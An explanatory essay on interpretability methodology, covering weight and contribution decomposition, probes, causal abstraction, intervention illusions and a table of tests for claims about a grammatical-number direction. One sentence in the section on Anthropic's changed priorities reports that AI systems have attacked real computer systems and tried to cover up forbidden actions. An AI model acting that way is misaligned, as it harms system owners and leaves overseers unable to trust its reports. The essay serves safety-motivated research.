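Because an artificial network's weights are known, researchers can define a unit by the operation it performs, an option neuroscientists rarely have. Sharkey proposes parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that sum to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and reproducing the network's behaviour on any one input should require as few of them as possible. Sharkey calls these components mechanisms and defines a feature as the property of the input that activates a mechanism.

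Suppose a layer doubles its first input and triples its second. We can write its weights as a sum in two ways:

| | First component's output | Second component's output |
|---|---|---|
| Split A | (2x, 0) | (0, 3y) |
| Split B | (x + 1.5y, x + 1.5y) | (x − 1.5y, −x + 1.5y) |

Both splits add up to (2x, 3y) for every input. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), split A needs only one component at a time, because the other component outputs zero, while split B always needs both. The method would therefore choose split A.

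In theory, decomposing a network's weights solves several problems with sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders can keep splitting features as their dictionaries grow, but components that must add up to fixed weights have less freedom to split. The components must also account for all of the weights, and one component can span several layers. When Sharkey wrote the post, the methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to show these benefits convincingly. Sharkey suspects neuroscientists have not developed anything similar because synapse strengths are much harder to measure than neural activity.

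Shai doubted that decomposing weights was fundamentally different from decomposing activations, and rewrote part of Sharkey's post as an argument for "activation decomposition". Another commenter noted that a decomposition could produce several components that researchers understand and one large remainder that they don't. A third wondered what would happen if two unrelated mechanisms both needed the full size of the same weight, since the components couldn't then divide it between them. Sharkey replied to Shai that the method naturally resembled the existing approach because it was designed to fix that approach's problems, and that it did not yet count as a new paradigm.

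The example supports both sides. If the inputs were always (1.5, 1) or (1.5, −1), split B would need only one component at a time and split A would need both, so the method would choose B even though the weights were the same. The choice of units therefore still depends on the data and on a preference for using few units at a time, as Shai suspected. But the sum gives researchers a check that autoencoders lack. Either split reproduces the layer on every input, including untested ones, whereas a dictionary that reconstructs familiar activations well may fail on new ones.

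Some researchers see less need for a decomposition, because a network's own neurons already perform definite operations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) points out that a perceptron neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

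In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata attributes polysemantic neurons in the early image network InceptionV1 to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools, rather than to superposition. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changes to its size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the claim about neural networks in general as a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, the case for replacing neurons with learned dictionaries becomes much weaker.

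Another approach measures how much each unit contributes to an output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) combines a unit's activation with the output's sensitivity to that unit. If an output is 2a − 3b, where a and b are the activations of two units, then activations of 4 and 2 give contributions of 8 and −6. A third unit with an activation of 10 contributes nothing if the output doesn't depend on it. The paper then uses a sparse autoencoder to look for groups of units that tend to contribute together, which it calls modes.

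In the image classifier ResNet-50, the autoencoders explained on average 85 per cent of the variation in contributions and 84 per cent of the variation in activations. But the modes from contributions matched image classes better, especially in intermediate layers. Removing 2 per cent of a layer's channels, chosen from the two modes most closely related to black widow spiders, made the network much worse at recognising those spiders and had little effect on other classes.

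A unit's contribution doesn't always predict the effect of removing it, although Melander and colleagues describe contributions as a direct causal measure. Suppose an output is ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the activations of two units. If both activations are 1, the output is 1. Removing either unit reduces it to 0, so each seems responsible for all of it. The paper's main method requires contributions to add up to the output, and assigns each unit one half. Both results are reasonable, but they measure different things. The autoencoder adds further uncertainty. Different random seeds hardly affected the quality of its fit, but that doesn't show that the same modes came back.

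Melander and colleagues also applied the method to models of the retina, where it revealed how the models' interneurons act together and what makes receptive fields change over time. They needed models because no one can calculate how sensitive a living retina's output is to each of its cells. The results apply to the real retina only to the extent that the models' internal units behave like real interneurons.

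### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to fully understand networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies model cognition at other levels of description. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

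Most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less.

The Jacobian lens suits the new priorities. It reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian lists how much each later value would change if each earlier value changed slightly, and the lens averages Jacobians over many tokens. This defines a concept partly by its later effects, but averaging can hide them. If a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the readout by grouping similar activations,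 calculating a separate Jacobian for each group, and giving little weight to groups that produced poor readouts. The result is still a single linear map for each layer, so it can't represent an effect that reverses from one context to another.

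## What should a claim about a unit have to show?

Hu and colleagues propose six principles for getting from a result about a network's internals to a claim about how the network works. First, results depend on how researchers measure. Second, the unit of explanation is a hypothesis. Third, a network may represent information it doesn't use in its computation. Fourth, knowing that a component matters doesn't tell researchers what it does. Fifth, they can know what several components do without knowing how those components depend on one another. Sixth, researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions, and then reconsider the unit they began with.

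The neuroscience record supports some of these requirements much better than others. The evidence is strongest for separating what a system represents from what it uses. It includes the silencing experiments in mice and a study of human vision cited by Hu and colleagues. In that study, researchers could decode an object's category across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex support treating the unit as a hypothesis, and the zebra finches' recovery of their songs supports separating a component's importance from its role.

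As an example of dependencies between components, Hu and colleagues describe work by Li and colleagues on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Neurons in the motor cortex on both sides of the brain were active during the wait. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its normal pattern of activity soon came back, but when they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait. Apparently either side could restore the other, which the researchers could not have learned by silencing only one.

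Hu and colleagues defend the principle about measurement mainly with studies of artificial networks, although the recordings from isolated and living retinas support it just as well. Their advice to look for what stays the same has the least support from neuroscience. Their examples are circuits that use much the same algorithm in models of different sizes even though the components differ, and autoencoders whose features vary while the subspace stays the same. In brains, the timescale of encoding varies between senses, and touch seems to depend on spike timing in rats but on firing rates in monkeys. Given this variation, researchers have good reason to test whether a result holds elsewhere and little reason to assume that it will.

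The principles are questions to ask, and they don't specify which results would count against a claim. For example, suppose a researcher claims that a direction in a language model encodes grammatical number and that its size encodes confidence. Grammatical number determines the choice between "the dog is" and "the dogs are". Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced how three models make this choice in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, so the first half of the claim is realistic, but they did not study confidence.

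"Size" here means the coefficient along the direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) measure a model's confidence in one word over another by the log-odds. If "are" has a probability of 0.2 and "is" has 0.05, the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.4. But at the last layer, these log-odds are a projection of the activation, as they were for "king" and "queen". A direction that controls the verb there would pass any test of whether its size matches confidence, because size and confidence are the same number apart from a scale factor.

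A better definition starts from how clearly the text shows whether there is one animal or several. "The dog" and "the dogs" make this clear, but "the sheep" doesn't. The model's behavior should also reflect this difference. When asked whether a sentence is about one animal or several, the model should answer "can't tell" more often if the coefficient indicates doubt.

### State what the description leaves out

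Researchers who make a claim about a direction should state what it discards, because without that the claim can't be tested, just as a rate code can't be tested without a stated time window. The claim about number, for example, keeps one coefficient for each noun and drops everything else in the activation. It should be compared, on the same sentences, with descriptions that keep something different, much as Jacobs and colleagues decoded the same retinal spikes under three codes. Hu and colleagues require checking neighbouring levels of description. The requirement to state what a description discards is an inference from the debate over rate and timing.

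A property that seems to be represented by one direction may instead be represented by several. For sentences such as "The man that the dog sees", Solinsky and Pakhomov found eight autoencoder features in Pythia-70M's word vectors that were higher for plural nouns and affected the verb. One responded mostly to words for people, such as "women" and "babies", and another to words for objects, such as "lamps" and "masks". Changing one feature in a plural sentence to its value in the matching singular sentence closed between 20 and 64 per cent of the gap in verb preference between the two sentences.

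The eight percentages add up to 360, so the features can't each account for a separate share of the effect. They may partly describe a single plural direction that the autoencoder split by topic. A researcher could test this by swapping one direction between singular and plural sentences, and then swapping the whole subspace that the eight features span. If swapping the subspace changed the verb in many more sentences than swapping the one direction, the claim about a single direction would fail.

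The second half of the claim might be wrong because the coefficient reflects quantity instead of certainty. In that case "a thousand dogs" would score higher than "two dogs", though both are certainly plural. The researcher also has to say which point size is measured from. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that their models mostly mark plural nouns and treat singular as the default. Suppose the coefficient is 0 for "dog", 8 for "dogs" and 4 for "sheep". If size means distance from 0, the model is least certain about "dog", even though "dog" is clearly singular. If it means distance from the midpoint, 4, the model is equally certain about "dog" and "dogs" and uncertain about "sheep". Only the second version is plausible, and it fails if ambiguous nouns are as far from the midpoint as clear ones, or if the distance follows quantity instead.

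No list of rivals is complete, so a direction that beats all of them is only the best candidate so far.

### Limit the decoder

A probe can succeed because it is flexible rather than because of anything in the network. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, trained a linear probe to predict the logarithm of a number from a model's activations. With only 26 numbers and 4,096 entries in each activation vector, the probe fitted perfectly at every layer, so its fit could not be used to choose between layers.

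With 26 vectors and 4,096 weights, a probe can almost always fit shuffled labels as well as the real ones. For example, if the vectors are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), a probe with weights (a, b, 0) outputs a for the first and b for the second, so a and b can be set to match any two labels. Cacioli therefore also required the main axis along which the activations varied to correlate with the logarithm at above 0.80, and tested interventions at several layers.

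Interventions have the same weakness if researchers are free to describe the network however they like. In causal abstraction, a network counts as implementing an algorithm if some map links the network's states to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect in both. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function of each layer, a network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every input produces a different activation and that some activation at each layer leads to each possible output. A complicated enough map can then work as a lookup table. It pairs each input's activation with the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input, and each altered set of values with some activation that produces the output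 the algorithm would give.

Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks to map Pythia models onto a simple algorithm for completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With these maps, models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100 per cent of test interventions, although they couldn't complete the sentences correctly. Linear maps approached a perfect match only in the fully trained model, so they still distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Testing maps on new kinds of sentence is therefore still useful.

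For grammatical number, the researcher could fit a linear probe on some nouns and test it on others, including irregular plurals such as "children". In a network with random word vectors, the vectors for "dogs" and "cats" have nothing in common, so memorising words wouldn't help the probe with new nouns. The first half of the claim fails if the probe does no better on new nouns than one trained on shuffled labels. The test of the second half has to use the direction already chosen for number. If the researcher needs to fit another probe to recover confidence, confidence lies along a different direction and the claim is wrong as stated.

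The drawback of this requirement is that a linear probe will miss codes like the one that small recurrent networks used to store sequences by scale. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never agreed on how to trade a probe's accuracy against its complexity. A reasonable compromise, inferred here rather than taken from their paper, is to choose the decoder before seeing the results, based on what the next layer could compute.

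### Show use as well as presence

Hu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. Grammatical number could easily be such a property in a model trained for another task, and a successful probe for it would then provide no evidence about how the model works.

A feature can also change a model's output when researchers set its value, even if the model doesn't normally use it that way. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70M that strongly and consistently produced plural verbs when they set it on the last word of sentences such as "The men that the dog sees". By the usual standard for interventions, it looked like a plural-verb feature. But in unaltered sentences of this kind, its value varied with the noun inside the clause, "dog", and the model didn't use it to make the verb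 agree with "men". They concluded that a feature should also take clearly different values in unaltered sentences that need a singular verb and those that need a plural one.

The best vector for detecting a concept may not be the best one for controlling the model's output. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared ways of finding a direction for a chosen concept in ten models, using 15 tasks that included telling singular pronouns from plural ones. Some methods used the activations themselves, and others used gradients, which measure how much the model's prediction error would change if the activations (or the weights) changed slightly. Methods based on activations were best at detecting concepts, and methods based on gradients were best at changing the output. When both kinds of vector came from simple averages and acted on activations,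 the gradient version had about twice the effect, provided the layer was suitable.

The entry of an activation that best detects a feature can have no effect on the model's output. Suppose changing a noun from singular to plural adds (4, 1) to the activation, and the log-odds of a plural verb equal three times the second entry. If both entries are equally noisy, the first is the better detector because it changes more. But increasing the first entry has no effect on the verb, while increasing the second raises the log-odds of a plural verb.

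Only part of the difference came from where the researchers measured. A word such as "she" affects the activations only once it is in the text, but an intervention has to act before the model produces it. Choosing autoencoder features at the earlier position raised their average effect from 0.050 to 0.075 in probability, still far below that of the gradient methods. A probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, so a mismatch between them doesn't refute a claim about a concept, but "this direction" is ambiguous until the researcher says which vector it refers to.

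Neuroscience suggests a further test that needs no intervention. Like a neuron's intersection information, the coefficient should be linked to the system's mistakes. Models sometimes choose the wrong verb after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet". If the model uses the coefficient to choose the verb, the coefficient at that point should tend to indicate "singular" on the sentences where the model wrongly writes "is". If errors are just as common when the coefficient is right, that would be evidence against the first half of the claim. If the second half is correct, "can't tell" answers should be most common on the sentences where the coefficient is near the midpoint. As in the brain, such a link would still be only a correlation.

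### Match interventions in size

Pushing an activation a long way in any direction will probably change the output. Cacioli therefore compared the direction for a number's size with ten random directions in a task where models judged which of two quantities was larger. At an early layer of Llama 3 8B, pushing along the number direction changed the answer probabilities 4.1 times as much as pushing along random ones. At a later layer, where the activations were most neatly ordered by size, the ratio was only 1.2. In a Mistral model, the two ratios were closer, at 2.9 and 2.3.

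Such a ratio is meaningful only if all the pushes are equally long, as the experiments on length and direction in Pythia showed. With only ten controls, a chosen direction that was no different from the others would still come first about 9 per cent of the time. Random directions are also a weak comparison, since they are nearly at right angles to everything the network uses. Directions for other real features, such as tense, are a harder comparison.

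The effect of intervening on a unit can also be too large. Tanyel and Ayvaz (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026) studied interventions that copy part of an activation from one input to another. A popular method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that copying the activation's projection onto it changes the output in the desired way. On the 29 tasks of a benchmark called CausalGym, copying along the learned direction typically scored two to three times as high as copying the entire activation.

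The earlier example shows how a part can have more effect than the whole. Copying the whole activation from a plural sentence adds (4, 1), which raises the log-odds of a plural verb by 3. Copying only the projection onto the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, adds (2.5, 2.5) and raises them by 7.5. The remainder, (1.5, −1.5), would have lowered them by 4.5. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts always add up to the effect of the whole. A part therefore has more effect than the whole only when the researcher has left out something with the opposite effect.

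Training often rewards such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the same method to match the effect of copying the whole activation, most of the excess over that effect disappeared. They also looked at 4,630 places in six small models where copying the whole activation had no detectable effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. The usual training still found a direction with an effect at 4,300 of them. They recommend reporting every learned effect as a multiple of the whole activation's effect and attributing any excess to the training objective. Where the whole activation has no effect, they recommend not treating a learned effect as evidence that the model uses the direction.

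In the worked claim, swapping the number coefficient should therefore change the verb more than moving the activation the same distance along other directions. The first half of the claim fails if the swap doesn't do this, or if it has an effect only where swapping the whole activation has none.

Controls matter even more for the second half, since almost any disturbance might make a model less sure. The researcher should move the coefficient in steps from its plural value to its singular value. If the coefficient encodes confidence, "can't tell" answers should become more common towards the midpoint and less common beyond it. The claim fails if the model switches straight from "several" to "one", or if pushes of the same size in unrelated directions produce as many "can't tell" answers.

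### Stay within normal activity

Drechsel and Herbold limited the strength of their interventions so that a score for predicting ordinary text stayed at or above 99 per cent of its normal value. This limit guards against general damage but doesn't guarantee that the model would ever produce the altered activation. Solinsky and Pakhomov swapped in values from matching sentences, which is safer because each value is normal by itself. The combination may still be abnormal, for instance when the vector for "dog" carries the plural value of "dogs".

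An abnormal combination can produce a localisation illusion like the one with polite and rude text, and Makelov and colleagues showed that the misleading effect can even be exactly the right size. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. For an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). If we replace their projection onto the diagonal between the first two values with the projection from a run on 5, they become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying just the third value, the only one that normally carries the signal to the output, would also give 5. Copying all three values gives 5 as well, so checking the size of the effect would not reveal the problem.

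Makelov and colleagues found the same kind of illusion in GPT-2 Small, on a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. Copying a learned direction in one perceptron layer reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7 per cent, while copying the whole layer increased it by 8 per cent. They then removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. If the direction had been genuine, this should have made little difference, but the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. For a direction in the residual stream, a similar test lowered the effect only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent. The two checks catch different errors, since this second direction passes the connection test but would count as inflated by Tanyel and Ayvaz's standard. Its effect exceeds the 123.6 per cent from copying the whole residual stream.

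According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. The toy network offers some support for this reply. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer would swap the roles of the "illusory" and genuine directions, so the distinction there depends on the choice of axes. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix a perceptron's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network, so the GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss than the toy example. But a pathway that is inactive on one task may be active on another, so the label "illusion" applies only to the tested sentences.

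Removing a direction can mislead in the opposite way. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda in which later components partly compensated for removed attention heads, by an amount that varied between inputs. Suppose a head adds 3 to the log-odds of the correct verb, and a later head that normally adds nothing adds 2 when the first is missing. Removing the first head then lowers the log-odds by only 1. Holding the later head at its normal output makes the drop the full 3, but it also puts the network into a combination of states that it wouldn't reach by itself. The recommendation to run the test both ways, with the later head free to respond and with it held fixed, is an inference from the finch and mouse experiments.

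If removing the direction leaves the verb unchanged, that therefore refutes the first half of the claim only if the verb also stays the same with later components held fixed. The first half is also refuted if the verb changes only when the coefficient goes beyond its normal range, or if the effect comes from the part of the direction that later layers ignore.

Normal activity may settle the second half before any intervention. Solinsky and Pakhomov look for number features with two separate ranges of values, one for singular and one for plural. The more cleanly a direction separates the two ranges, the less room it leaves between them for intermediate degrees of certainty. If "sheep" always falls into one range or the other, the coefficient has no middle values to indicate doubt, and a researcher who tested such values would be creating them. Differences within each range might still matter,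 but the researcher would have to test those instead.

### Repeat the result and word it carefully

One pair of verbs is a poor test of whether a unit represents grammatical number. A model's choice between "is" and "are" also depends on whether it is about to write a phrase like "is running", so Solinsky and Pakhomov measured the preference for singular or plural verbs across 367 pairs. The test also needs more than one kind of sentence, because they found a feature that affected the verb only when other words separated the verb from its subject.

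Results also changed between models. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B each had one dominant plural feature, whereas Pythia-70M had several. In sentences like "The man that the dog sees", giving a plural noun the singular value of this feature closed 56 per cent of the gap in Gemma, and giving a singular noun the plural value closed 26 per cent. In Llama, the figures were 46 and 69 per cent. The tendency to mark plurals and leave singulars as the default appeared in all three models, but the size of the effects and the number of features differed. Autoencoder features often change with the training seed too, so the researcher should check that the direction appears again after retraining with a new seed.

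If the direction doesn't reappear, or works only for a few verbs, the claim that it "encodes grammatical number" is too broad. Testing the second half of the claim, that the coefficient reflects confidence, requires examples that are uncertain for different reasons. "The sheep" is ambiguous because the singular and plural look alike, while a smudged word in a scanned text is ambiguous because it is hard to read. If the coefficient moves towards the midpoint only for words like "sheep", it may reflect a fact about those nouns rather than confidence.

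Joshi and colleagues add that a claim should be worded no more strongly than its type of evidence supports. They distinguish associations, the average effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened for a particular input. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. For example, papers called a component "the circuit" for a behaviour when they had shown only that changing it was enough to alter the behaviour, which might also be true of other components. The figure depends on how the annotators ranked particular verbs, and Joshi and colleagues attribute it more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

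The worked claim uses the verb "encodes". Joshi and colleagues say this word can suggest a counterfactual claim, which is the strongest type. In neuroscience, it usually means only that activity depends on a variable. A probe could show that "this direction encodes number" in the neuroscientist's sense and still fall far short of supporting the counterfactual claim. It is safer to write what the test found. A successful probe supports "a linear probe can read number from this layer for these nouns", and a successful swap supports "changing this coefficient changes the verb in these sentences". To say that the model uses the direction to make verbs agree, a researcher needs both results, along with the checks on size and normal activity.

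A weaker claim needs fewer tests. Someone who only wants to detect plural nouns can skip intervention tests, as long as the detector works on new text.

### The tests for each part of the claim

| Part of the claim | Test | Refuting result | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction is enough | Swap it, then a larger subspace, on the same sentences | The subspace changes many more verbs | Hu and colleagues; stating what is left out is inferred |
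| Number is present | Fit a linear probe on some nouns and test it on others | It does no better than with shuffled labels | Inferred from Cacioli and Sutter and colleagues |
| The model uses it | Swap the coefficient; compare its normal values with the model's errors | The verb stays the same, or errors are unrelated to the coefficient | Hu and colleagues, Solinsky and Pakhomov; the test on errors is inferred |
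| The effect is specific | Compare equally long pushes, and a swap of the whole activation | Other directions do as much, or the whole activation does nothing | Cacioli, Tanyel and Ayvaz; using other real features is inferred |
| The effect is normal | Use natural values; remove the part that later layers ignore; hold later components fixed | The effect needs abnormal values or the ignored part | Makelov and colleagues, Hu and colleagues; holding components fixed is inferred |
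| Size follows certainty | Vary ambiguity and quantity separately | Size follows quantity, or "sheep" is as far from the midpoint as "dogs" | Inferred from experiments on contrast and memory |
| The model treats size as certainty | Move the coefficient through the midpoint | "Can't tell" answers rise no more than after other pushes | Inferred |
| The result is general | Use new verbs, sentences, seeds and models | It holds only in the original set | Hu and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues |

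Published results make the first half doubtful for Pythia-70M, unless its eight plural features turn out to share a direction. It is more plausible for Gemma and Llama, where the same feature dominated in every kind of sentence tested, although it closed less than half the gap in some of them. Solinsky and Pakhomov don't test the second half, but they found that singular is mostly the default. This counts against the simplest version of the second half, in which a larger coefficient means more confidence about number. At best, a larger coefficient could mean more confidence that a noun is plural.
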